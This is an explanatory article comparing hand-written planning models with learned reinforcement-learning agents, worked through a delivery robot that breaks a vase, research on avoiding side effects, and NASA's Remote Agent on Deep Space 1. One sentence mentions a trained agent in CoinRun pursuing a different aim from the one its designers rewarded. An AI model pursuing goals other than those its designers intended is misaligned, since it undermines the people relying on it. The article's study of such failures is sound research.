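# Learned and hand-written world models in AI planning: how trained agents and classical planners come to treat actions as good or bad

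## Where an agent's model of the world and its standard of success come from

Automated planning and reinforcement learning are the two main approaches in artificial intelligence to sequential decisions, in which each action changes what later actions can achieve. A planning program receives a description of the world and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without a description of the world. It acts, receives a number after each action (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. The two fields developed mostly separately, and each has its own account of what makes an action good.

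### The planner's problem

Both fields use the words state, action and transition. A state describes the world at one moment, an action is something the agent can do, and a transition is the step from one state to the next.

Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, illustrate these with a dog. The state is a list of facts: the dog is in the bedroom, the dog is hungry, the dog is brown. Anything missing from the list counts as false, so this dog is not dirty. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which add some facts to the list and delete others. Moving the dog from bedroom to kitchen requires that the dog be in the bedroom; it deletes that fact and adds that the dog is in the kitchen. In symbols, action a turns state s into

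s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, the old facts minus the deleted ones plus the added ones. The dog is still hungry and still brown, because the action touches neither fact.

A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal, a set of actions, each with preconditions and effects, and, optionally, a cost for each action. The goal is a condition, such as "the dog is not hungry", and many different states may satisfy it. A solution is a plan, which is a sequence of actions that makes the goal true by the end, with each action's preconditions holding when the agent takes it. "Classical" means that the agent knows the state and that each action has exactly one outcome. Engineers usually write the problem in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The part that lists preconditions and effects is the action model.

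The rule that an action changes only the things listed in its effects keeps the descriptions short, but it is a big assumption. If moving the dog leaves mud on the carpet and no engineer listed mud as an effect, the planner will calculate as if the carpet were still clean.

### The learner's problem

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action can have several possible outcomes, and behaviour is scored with rewards. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

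A policy is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The agent therefore has a mild incentive to reach the reward sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

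The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows its policy. Suppose the dog obeys a call to the kitchen four times in five and otherwise stays put, that its arrival brings a reward of 1 and ends the task, and that γ is 0.9. The value V of "dog in bedroom", for an agent that keeps calling, then satisfies

V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V,

because either the reward comes at once or the agent is back where it started, one discounted step later. V comes out at about 0.98. Equations like this one, which tie the value of a state to the values of its successors, are Bellman equations. Action values work the same way, except that they fix the first action too, and an agent with accurate action values needs no further foresight: it can simply take the action with the highest number.

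Goals and rewards differ little mathematically. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2023) treats both in a single formalism, since one can rewrite the usual reward-based problems as problems of reaching a goal at least expected cost. The review also notes that a plan covers only the states along one path from start to goal, while a complete policy covers every state. If something knocks the agent off the plan's path, the planner has to run again.

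The fields differ mainly in how much the agent knows about the process. Chen and colleagues rank five levels of access. At the lowest, the agent has a single run, knows neither transitions nor rewards, and learns only the results of the actions it takes. At the second, the world resets after each episode, as is common in reinforcement learning. At the third, the agent can query a simulator from any state. At the fourth, it knows all the probabilities and rewards, and at the fifth, where classical planners work, it has the same knowledge in a compact, structured form like the dog's list of facts. Moerland (2021), in *The Intersection of Planning and Learning*, uses reversibility as the criterion, so an agent has a model if it can go back to a state and try something else.

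### Two questions that people run together

The model of how the world changes and the standard of success can each be written by hand, and a system can learn either one without the other, so a single label of "learned" or "hand-written" may not describe both.

| | People write the standard of success | The system infers the standard from people's behaviour or judgements |
|---|---|---|
| People write the world model | A classical planner with an action model and a goal | Goal recognition: a planner estimates which goal an observed agent is pursuing |
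| The system learns from experience how the world responds | MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model and receives reward for winning | An agent trained on human comparisons of video clips of its behaviour |

Goal recognition is probably the least familiar of these. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, describes a version that he and Ramírez published in 2010. Someone on a grid moves up twice from the middle, and the observer has a list of targets the person might be heading for. For each target, a planner compares the length of the shortest route that includes the observed moves with that of the shortest route that does not. Bayes' rule is then used to convert these differences into a probability for each target, which is lower if including the moves makes the route longer. People still supply the list of targets, so the goal is only partly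 inferred.

The bottom row needs a caveat too. Núñez-Molina and colleagues note for each method whether it uses a given action model, learns one, or has none, and plenty of reinforcement learning is in the last group. Such "model-free" agents learn which actions pay without any explicit prediction of what the actions do. (Whether a prediction forms somewhere inside the network anyway is a matter for experiment.)

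AI systems are rarely learned in full, because in most of them, including most that people describe as learned, a person specifies the standard of success. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that in AI research "the reward function is provided by the engineer". In animals, it came from evolution. MuZero, for example, learns how a chess position changes after a move, but a person decided that the goal was to win.

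Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising a cumulative sum of reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this requires the designer's preferences to make all outcomes comparable on one scale. A designer who cares about both speed and safety, but has no rate at which to exchange them, must invent one to write a reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a practical problem. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task makes learning very slow, because the agent may take a long time to stumble on it and then cannot easily tell which of its actions led to it. Designers therefore have a reason to add rewards for intermediate steps, but each addition creates another chance to reward the wrong thing.

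### Standards learned from people

For some tasks, it is hard to write a reward function. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg. One alternative is to give the agent demonstrations. It can copy the demonstrated actions directly, or infer a reward function that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning) and then train on that. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a related method to teach a simulated agent a backflip. A network trained with human feedback rated how similar the agent's motion was to a single video, and the rating served as the reward.

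The other way is to ask people to judge. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the usual loop. The current policy, random at first, produces short clips of behaviour, and a person (or a program standing in for one) says which of two clips is better. A reward model then adjusts its scores so that the preferred clips score higher. This assumes that the bigger the gap in score, the more reliably people prefer the higher-scoring clip. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy on the model's scores, and the loop starts again. The 2017 work adopted this design because having a person reward every action directly would take far too many hours. The agent therefore maximises a prediction of human judgement, which can be wrong about kinds of behaviour that no one compared.

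### What "good" means in each approach

For a planner, an action is good if it belongs to a plan that reaches the goal, and better if the plan's total action cost is low. Preconditions express prohibitions, because a planner cannot use an action whose preconditions aren't met. Anything that isn't in the goal, the action costs or the action model has no effect on which plan the planner chooses.

For a learner, an action is good if the expected return after it, as estimated from experience, is high. The true action values follow from the MDP, but the agent has only estimates, which are best for situations it has met often. A learner can thus pick a poor action because its reward favours the action or because its estimate is off. When a planner errs, it has usually derived its plan correctly from a wrong description of the problem.

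*A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making* (Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone, 2016) describes both weaknesses in a robot that ran errands in an office building at the University of Texas. The robot often failed when it relied only on planning with the model it was given, and often could not finish its tasks in a reasonable time when it relied only on reinforcement learning. Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone had the planner rule out unreasonable choices and let the robot learn among the rest. This worked even with the same imperfect model that had failed on its own. The evidence comes from one robot in one building, but it suggests that a model too inaccurate to follow can still be accurate enough to narrow the options.

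### What people mean by "world model"

Authors mean different things by a model of the world. Chen and colleagues mean the descriptions that engineers write for planners. Murphy means the transition probabilities together with the rewards, so his model includes the standard of success. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as a compact representation of the environment that lets an agent predict how the environment will change.

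World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason with small-scale models of reality. It sorts current systems by their output. Renderers produce images for people to look at, simulators produce states that a program can compute with, and planners produce actions. A video generator can therefore count as a world model even if its buildings fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. "Planner" is also a much broader term here than in classical planning, since it includes trained robot controllers that map camera images directly to movements.

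*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations from actions, an agent model predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts the actual interaction between the two. These models can differ greatly in size. In the paper's example, the environment holds a hidden bit, which one action resets at random and the other leaves alone, and the agent sees only a noisy reading of it. To predict readings under every possible sequence of actions, a model has to track how confident to be about the bit's value, and longer and longer runs of the "leave alone" action produce infinitely many degrees of confidence. But if a controller always resets the bit after at most two such actions, a finite model can predict everything the controller and environment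 will do together.

A trained network that predicts its own runs perfectly may have learned only the world as its current policy visits it, and may be unable to predict what would happen if it acted differently. For comparing planners with learners, the useful sense of "world model" is a model of the environment, meaning whatever a system uses to predict the results of an action, including actions it would not normally take.

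### Learners and solvers

In his classic 2018 paper comparing learners and solvers, Geffner treats both kinds of program as ways to compute a function from inputs to outputs. A learner derives the function from data or experience and then applies it quickly. A solver, such as a classical planner, computes each output afresh from a model of the problem.

Geffner's best illustration comes from Atari video games. DQN, a deep reinforcement-learning program, needs a great deal of training and then chooses moves without looking ahead. IW(1) is a simple search that looks ahead through possible moves and discards any state in which no feature is true for the first time. It needs no training and takes about half a second per move in one version. The two play about equally well. Geffner likens learners such as DQN to the fast, intuitive system that Daniel Kahneman describes in human thought, and solvers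 such as IW(1) to the slow, analytical one. He argues that solvers have a generality that learners lack, because a solver can start at once on a new problem given in the right notation, whereas a learner needs experience with related problems. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) restates the trade-off in nearly the same terms.

Geffner also credits solvers with transparency, but his own example, IW(1), does not fit this well. It played Atari by running the game's emulator forward, with no list of preconditions and effects to read. A classical planner is transparent because its action model is readable, and search alone does not provide that transparency. Geffner's view of the limits of learners is also partly out of date. He held that neural networks take inputs of a fixed size and considered attention mechanisms a doubtful remedy, but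 today's language models rely on attention and accept inputs of widely varying length. Some systems are both learners and planners. Geffner describes AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, as a learner with a planner as its teacher. Moerland found that it breaks the usual definitions because it searches a model like a planner but also keeps a general policy like a learner.

Four questions pick out the differences better than either label:

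1. Where did the system's model of the world come from, if it has one?
2. Where did its standard of success come from?
3. How far can someone predict its behaviour, especially in situations that its designers did not try?
4. When the behaviour is wrong, what can people change to correct it, and how sure can they be that the change worked?

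## One delivery task solved by a planner and by a learner

A robot in cell A of a small building has to carry a parcel to cell G. The short route, through cell V, takes two moves, and the long route, through B, C and D, takes four. A vase stands in V, and the robot breaks it whenever it enters that cell. To keep the arithmetic short, every passage is one-way towards G, so the robot's only choice is its first move, to V or to B. Every delivery starts with the robot back at A and a new vase in V.

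### The planner's version

Engineers would write this task in PDDL, whose way of describing actions comes from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. Drew McDermott and his colleagues created PDDL in 1998 so that different planners could compete on the same problems. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain holds the actions, and the problem holds the starting facts and the goal. Without its headers, the delivery task looks like this:

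```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (link ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))))

(:init (at A) (link A V) (link V G)
       (link A B) (link B C) (link C D) (link D G))
(:goal (at G))
```

The terms with question marks are blanks, which the planner fills with cells. If it fills them with A and V, it gets the action "move from A to V". The robot can take this action if it is at A and a link runs from A to V. Afterwards it is at V and no longer at A. With six cells, there are 36 ways to fill the two blanks, but only six of them match a link.

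Breadth-first search checks all plans of one move, then all plans of two moves, and so on. From the starting state it finds two possible moves and puts their results, "at V" and "at B", in a queue. It takes "at V" out of the queue and finds one move from there, which leads to "at G". That satisfies the goal, so the search stops before reaching C and returns the plan of moving from A to V and then from V to G. This is a shortest plan, because the search checks plans in order of length. Breadth-first search is also sound, meaning that any plan it returns works in the model, and complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever the model allows one.

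On larger problems this is far too slow. Ten parcels that can each be in any of six cells give about 60 million arrangements. Most modern planners therefore use a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. The A* algorithm adds this estimate to the cost of the moves made so far and always continues from the state with the lowest sum. If the heuristic never overestimates, A* is guaranteed to find a plan with the lowest total cost.

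A common way to get a heuristic is delete relaxation, in which the planner solves an easier version of the problem where actions never make anything false. A robot that moves from A to V is then at both A and V. After one round of moves the delivery robot is at A, V and B, and after two it is also at C and G, so the estimate from A is 2. The same method gives 1 from V and 3 from B. A* then scores V at 1 + 1 = 2 and B at 1 + 3 = 4, so it goes through V without looking beyond B.

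These estimates happen to be exact, but relaxed estimates are too low when a plan has to restore something that an earlier move undid. If the passages ran both ways and the robot had to visit G and return to A, it would need four moves, but the relaxed estimate would still be two, because the robot never stops being at A in the relaxed problem. Geffner explains that the relaxed problem is much easier because nothing gets undone, so the planner can solve each part of the goal separately and join the plans end to end. Chen and colleagues list two well-known heuristics built on this idea, LM-cut and FF. LM-cut never overestimates, while FF sometimes does and so suits planners that need a good plan quickly rather than the best one. With either heuristic, the relaxation only guides the search, and the planner still checks its plan against the full model.

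The vase breaks because nothing in the PDDL text mentions it. The planner compares two moves with four and correctly picks two.

An engineer who sees the broken vase can add the starting fact (fragile V) and one more precondition:

```
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (link ?from ?to)
                     (not (fragile ?to)))
```

Now the only possible first move is to B, so the planner returns the long route. Anyone who reads the new line can see that no valid plan will enter V. If the long route did not exist, the planner would run out of states to try and report that there is no plan, leaving the parcel at A and the vase unbroken.

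The ban covers only the move action, and only the cells that someone has marked as fragile. If the robot later gets a second way to travel, the engineer has to add the precondition to that action too. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies a more general ban, a condition that must stay false throughout the plan, whichever actions the plan uses. The planner learns during the search which states lead unavoidably to the forbidden condition, so it can turn back early. Forbidding a broken vase in this way is stricter than adding "the vase is intact" to the goal, because a goal only has to hold at the end. A robot that could fetch a new vase could break the old one and still meet the goal.

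### The learner's version

The learner finds out where a move leads by making it, since it receives no list of links or preconditions. Someone still has to write the reward, which here is −1 for each move plus 10 for reaching G, again with no term for the vase. With no discounting (γ = 1), the short route is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the long route 10 − 4 = 6.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to learn from such rewards. The agent keeps a table of action values, in which Q(s, a) is its estimate for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates one entry:

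Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)],

where the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The part in square brackets is what the latest step suggests the action is worth. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards it. With α = 0.5, the estimate moves halfway.

Suppose that all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5. The estimates for the robot's two possible first moves then develop as follows:

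| Trips along the route | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move to V (short route) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 8 |
| First move to B (long route) | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 6 |

For quite a while, the long route looks much worse to the robot than it is. Each update carries information back by only one cell, so on the first trip the reward at G affects only the estimate for the last move. On the second trip it reaches the estimate for the move before that, and so on. The estimate for the first move on the long route takes four trips to reach, and until then it reflects only the penalty for moving.

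A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. A greedy robot that starts with every estimate in this table at 0 tries the long route once or twice and never again, because the short route has a higher estimate by the robot's second trip through V. Learners therefore need some exploration. A common method is to take a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. At ε = 0.1, the robot makes a random choice at A on one delivery in ten, and half of those choices send it to B.

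Exploration has its own cost. A robot that has correctly learned to prefer the long route, but still explores at this rate, will break a vase on about one delivery in twenty. Q-learning's estimates leave this cost out, because the update assumes that the agent will take the best action next, whatever it really does. Singh et al. call such methods "off-policy" and point out that they can separate exploration from control. (Sarsa, a close relative, updates on the action that the agent actually takes next, which makes a difference when people interrupt a learner.)

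### Pricing the vase

To protect the vase, the designer can add a penalty p for entering V. The short route is then worth 8 − p, and the long route is still worth 6. The routes tie when p is 2, and the long route is better only when p is more than 2. The designer therefore has to know how much longer the detour is in order to choose a large enough penalty. If the detour took ten moves instead of four, it would be worth 0, and the penalty would have to be more than 8.

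A planner can use penalties too. If entering V adds a penalty of p, the short plan totals 2 + p and the long one 4, so the threshold is again 2. The difference from a ban is clearest when there is no detour. A planner with a ban then returns no plan, but a robot with a penalty, choosing between the short route and staying at A for a reward of 0, will break the vase if the penalty is below 8. People sometimes want this trade-off, for instance if the parcel is medicine and the vase is cheap, and a ban can't express it.

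The planner recalculates with a new penalty at once, whereas the learner has to discover it. Suppose the robot's estimate for the short route has settled at 8, and the designer then adds a penalty of 5. On the next trip, the move to V brings −6 (1 for the move and 5 for the vase), and the rest of the route is still worth 9, which gives a new value of 3. The estimate moves halfway towards that value, from 8 to 5.5. After another trip it is 4.25, then about 3.6, and it approaches 3 without going below it.

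The true value of the long route is 6, so the robot should now switch. But suppose training included only a few trips through B and left the estimate for the long route at 2. (In the table, seven trips raise the estimate from 0 to only 1.8.) A greedy robot will keep taking the short route, because its estimate for that route never drops below 3. It will break vases and incur the penalty forever, since it never takes the long route and so never gets the experience that would correct the estimate.

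A little exploration would fix this. After the seventh trip in the table, two more trips through B would raise the long route's estimate to about 3.8. With ε at 0.1, the learner would need about 40 deliveries on average to make those two trips. But many systems stop exploring when training ends, and then nothing corrects the estimate.

The timing of the penalty also matters. If the penalty of 5 had been there from the first day, a greedy robot starting with a table of zeros would have tried V once, lowered V's estimate to −3, and settled on the long route, whose estimate never falls below −1.5. The learning rule and the final rewards are the same in both histories, but the robot ends up on different routes, so the reward function alone isn't enough to predict which route it will take.

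### Why learned behaviour is often only semi-optimal

The robot that won't switch doesn't contradict the theory, because Q-learning comes with a guarantee that applies only under certain conditions. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 if the following hold:

- There are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and the agent stores its estimates in a table.
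- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each action in each state, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

The condition on learning rates requires them to shrink, but not too fast. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet it, while a fixed rate of 0.5 does not. In the delivery task a fixed rate does no harm, because nothing is random. But suppose the vase survived half of the robot's passes, and the robot received the penalty of 5 only when the vase broke. The short route would then be worth 5.5 on average, slightly less than the long one. If the robot used a fixed rate of 0.5, two passes in a row without a breakage would always push its estimate of the short route above 6, and it would prefer the wrong route again.

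The proof also covers tasks without discounting, provided that every policy eventually reaches a final state where nothing more happens. Tsitsiklis describes this condition in a 1994 analysis of the algorithm. The one-way passages ensure it holds here, because a robot could shuttle between A and B forever if they ran both ways.

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary world built from a stack of cards. Each card records one step the agent has taken, with the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and the cards are stacked in order with the most recent on top. To take an action in this world, a player goes down the stack to the most recent card for that state and action, and tosses a coin that comes up heads with a probability equal to that step's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to the next state written there, keeping only the cards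 below. On tails, the player throws the card away and looks for an older one for the same state and action. If there are none left, the player collects the starting estimate and stops. Watkins and Dayan show that the numbers in the Q-table are exactly the optimal values for this imaginary world. As the stack grows, the imaginary world comes to match the real one, provided that the conditions hold.

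So a Q-learner acts optimally for a world built from its own past experience. The robot that keeps breaking vases has many cards for V and only a few for B, and in the world those cards describe, V is the better choice. This is the main reason learned behaviour tends to be good but not optimal. Training time is finite, and an agent that learns to act well spends most of it on the actions that already looked best, so it learns little about the others. Its estimates for those neglected actions can stay wrong for as long as its behaviour is good enough to keep it away from them.

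Large systems don't even have the guarantee. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) notes that DQN, the Atari program, uses a variant of Q-learning. DQN has a neural network in place of the table, because no table could hold an entry for every possible screen. Watkins had already shown in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table. A network also changes its estimates for many situations at once, so it can do well in places it has never visited, or badly. (A trained agent can also pursue a different aim from the one its designers rewarded, as happened in the game CoinRun, but that is a separate problem from poor estimates.)

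### Why no one can list everything that matters

Even a careful engineer could have left out the vase, because, as researchers realised early on, no description of a real environment can be complete. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program has to prove that the parcel is still on the robot after the robot has moved, and ordinary logic does not allow it to assume so. Someone has to state that moving leaves the parcel on the robot, the walls standing and the lights on. With 10 actions and 100 facts, that comes to nearly 1,000 statements about what doesn't change, a difficulty known as the frame problem.

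STRIPS assumes that an action changes only the facts listed in its effects, so nobody has to list everything the action leaves unchanged. If someone forgets to list an effect, the planner assumes that the fact it would have changed stays the same.

The vase is an example of a related difficulty, the ramification problem, which is that no one can list everything an action changes. Moving into V changes the robot's position, but it also knocks over the vase and spills the water. The water then soaks the carpet and may leak into the room below.

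The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every precondition of an action. McCarthy illustrated it in 1977 with the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who have to cross a river in a small boat. Someone who hears the solution could object that the boat might have a leak or no oars. If you add that the boat is sound and has oars, he could object that a sea monster might swallow it, and he can always think of another condition. The delivery robot's move from A to B likewise requires a charged battery, a dry floor and an open door, and any list of conditions an engineer writes will leave some out.

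McCarthy proposed circumscription, a formal rule for assuming that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. A program can then conclude that the boat will get across, and withdraw that conclusion if someone mentions a leak. Classical planners make a similar but cruder assumption, that an action's listed preconditions are the only ones.

A learner avoids part of the difficulty because it will discover that wheels slip on a wet floor the first time it drives on one. But experience teaches it only what its actions do. A robot could learn to predict exactly how the vase will break and still drive through V if its reward doesn't depend on the vase. Learned models are also incomplete, because they cover only what the agent has encountered and what its sensors and state description can capture. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects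 of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, conclude that some incompleteness is inevitable in any model, whether handwritten or learned.

### Planning to avoid side effects that the goal doesn't mention

Suppose now that the action model includes the fact "the vase is intact", which moving into V deletes. The goal is still only to be at G, so an ordinary planner still takes the short route. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues study this situation in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), where the model can represent the damage but the goal leaves it out. They define a side effect as any change to the state that is not specified in the goal.

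Their simplest method is to rewrite the problem so that an existing planner can find a plan that changes as few facts as possible. After reaching its original goal, the plan must tick off every other fact in the model, with a penalty of 1 for each fact that has changed and 0 for the rest. The plan with the lowest total penalty therefore has the fewest side effects. In the delivery task, the short route changes two facts outside the goal (the robot has left A, and the vase is broken), while the long route changes only the first, so the planner chooses the long route.

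The planner would also take a route of a thousand moves, because this scheme doesn't penalise moves, and it counts a broken vase the same as a displaced speck of dust. Klassen and colleagues therefore also look at whom a change affects. For example, a robot that keeps a screwdriver after finishing a job may find it handy but inconvenience everyone else who needs it. In a second method, the planner receives a list of goals that other agents might have and minimises the number that its plan makes unreachable for them. A third method counts how many of the other agents' existing plans would stop working, since having to replan is annoying even if the goal is still possible.

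The main example is a robot truck that leaks oil as it drives to a factory. A beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil, but the truck can clean it from up to three cells. The ordinary plan made all three of the animals' possible goals unreachable. The plan that changed the fewest facts also made all three unreachable, although it reduced the changes from 17 to 13. The plan meant to protect the animals' goals made only one unreachable.

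The researchers tested 12 problems. When the planner protected other agents' goals, it blocked none of them in any problem except the truck problem. The ordinary plan already blocked none in seven of the 12, so protecting the goals could only help in the other five. Changing fewer facts doesn't always do less harm. In one problem, about robots painting floor tiles, the plan that changed the fewest facts blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

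All three methods were slow, taking at least ten times as long as the ordinary planner, which needed about half a second per problem. In one case, tripling the number of objects by adding irrelevant ones raised the fewest-changes method's time from about 8 seconds to more than 200. The methods also consider only what other agents can do immediately after the plan ends, and assume that no one else acts while the robot is working. People still have to list the other agents' goals, which brings back some of the original difficulty of listing what matters.

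*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning by giving an agent an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible. Klassen and colleagues object that an agent may preserve its own abilities and still get in others' way. For example, a tall robot can easily get something down from a high shelf where it put it, but a shorter colleague can't.

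None of this helps if the model contains no facts about the vase. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise expect learned action models to affect the risk of side effects in two ways. An engineer who writes both the model and the goal has to think about the relevant part of the world, but someone who writes a goal for a learned model may not know which facts it contains, or may expect the planner to fill in the gaps with common sense. Forgotten side effects could therefore become more common. But a large learned model may also include facts about vases that no engineer would have bothered to write down, and a planner could then use them.

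Saisubramanian and colleagues describe another option, a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the planner first assumes that it may not change any feature of the world it is unsure about. If a plan can reach the goal without changing any of them, the agent carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person which features it may change. The delivery robot would take the long route without asking, and would ask about the vase only if V were the only way through. This is less drastic than a plain ban, which would leave the parcel at A in that case, but the vase again has to be in the model.

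Saisubramanian and colleagues start with agents that know nothing about their side effects, such as a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. The robot learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, but keeps it separate from its task reward. People set a limit, called the slack, on how much task reward the robot may give up. Within that limit, it chooses the behaviour with the lowest penalty. The slack needed to avoid the side effects completely is the robot's best possible task reward minus the best it can get when all harmful actions are disabled. For the delivery robot that is 8 − 6 = 2, the same number as the threshold for the vase penalty. But the penalty no longer has to be above 2. Because it is never added to the task reward, even a penalty of 1 sends the robot the long way round when the slack is 2.

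In simulated box-pushing and driving tasks, the kind of feedback made a large difference. Agents learned from the fewest examples when a person watched them work, stopped them before a bad action and named a better one, but this required the person's constant attention. Demonstrations took less work but were less reliable because they gave the agent no information about states the demonstrator never visited. Agents could also learn by exploring on their own. The researchers did this in simulation because an agent exploring in the real world would have to cause side effects to learn about them.

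The agent also has to perceive what makes an action harmful. When the type of floor was removed from the box-pushing robot's state description, the robot could no longer tell a push over the rug from a push over bare floor, and it became worse at avoiding the damage. Similarly, a delivery robot that can't detect vases could learn that some moves bring a penalty, but not how to recognise such moves elsewhere.

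Some side effects are unavoidable whatever the agent learns. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a car that has to drive through puddles because every road to its destination has them. For such cases, the researchers suggest changing the environment instead. The agent shows a person examples of how it plans to do its task, and the person looks for an easy change that prevents the damage and leaves the task possible. In the delivery task, someone could move the vase. This requires no change to the robot's model, but someone has to notice the problem first. The researchers limit both of their methods to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, partly because people often discover such effects only after the system is in use.

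## Remote Agent: a hand-written model flies a spacecraft

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. One of them was Remote Agent, a control program built around a planner and hand-written models of the spacecraft. It controlled the probe twice between 17 and 21 May 1999, and this was the first time NASA had run an AI planner on board a spacecraft.

Ground teams usually write a timed list of commands for a spacecraft and check it against the spacecraft's operating rules. Remote Agent received goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives its goals for the flight as spending an hour a day working out where the spacecraft was and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. People wrote both the model and the goals, as they did for the delivery robot's planner, but this model was far larger, and nobody could check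 a plan before the spacecraft carried it out.

### The four parts

Remote Agent's mission manager stored the goals and selected the ones for the next few days. The planner worked out which activities would achieve them and when each activity should happen. The executive broke each activity down into commands, sent these to the ordinary flight software and monitored the results. A diagnosis program called Livingstone inferred from sensor readings which components were working.

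The spacecraft, for example, photographed asteroids to work out its position. The planner's model listed these pictures as a requirement of the navigation goal, so the planner queried the navigation software for suitable asteroids and scheduled the pictures. The model also required the camera to point at the asteroid, so the planner queried the attitude-control software for how long the turn would take and added the turn to the plan. When the time came, the executive converted "take navigation pictures" into individual camera commands and kept checking that the camera was on.

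Livingstone received a copy of every command. If the executive switched the camera on, Livingstone's model predicted that the switch sensor would read "on" and that current would flow. When the readings didn't match the prediction, Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of faults that would explain them, and then for the easiest repair, such as resetting a device or repeating the command. If every repair failed, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in a standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the fault.

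Livingstone's makers gave most components an extra "unknown" mode that was consistent with any behaviour, rather than trying to list every way a component could fail. Livingstone could therefore diagnose a failed valve even if no engineer had foreseen how it would fail. This partly solves the qualification problem, because the program can detect that some unlisted condition has gone wrong.

### Building a plan from tokens and timelines

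In the delivery task, moves happen one after another and have no duration. A spacecraft's activities differ in length and overlap. Jónsson, Morris and colleagues (2000), in *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, describe how the planner handled this. It kept a timeline for each thing that could change, such as the engine, the camera or the direction in which the spacecraft pointed. Each timeline was a row of tokens, and a token is a stretch of time during which one activity or state continues:

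```
Attitude  | turn A to B |         point at B         | turn B to C |
Engine    |     standby     |  thrust towards B  |     standby     |
```

The model had 18 timelines and 42 types of activity or state, with rules about which tokens had to accompany which. The rule for thrusting required engine standby immediately before and after, a pointing token that covered the whole burn, and 2,416 watts of power. PDDL separates actions from facts, but in this model one token could represent both. For example, pointing at B is something the spacecraft has to keep doing, and it is also a condition for thrusting towards B.

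The planner started with only the starting state and the goals, and filled one gap at a time. Given a token for thrusting towards B, it looked for a token for pointing at B. If there was none, it added one, which then required a token for turning to B before it. When a choice led to a contradiction, the planner went back to its most recent choice and tried another option. It stopped when every token had the accompanying tokens that the model required. The plan could leave start and end times as ranges, so the executive could adjust if a turn took longer than expected.

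Jónsson and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound and complete, but on its own it could not generate the plans that the flight needed. The processor ran at 25 MHz, and Remote Agent could use at most 45% of it. The engineers therefore wrote search-control rules that set the order in which the planner tried its options and removed some of them. These rules made the planner incomplete, so it could miss a plan that the model allowed. Even with the rules, each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to generate.

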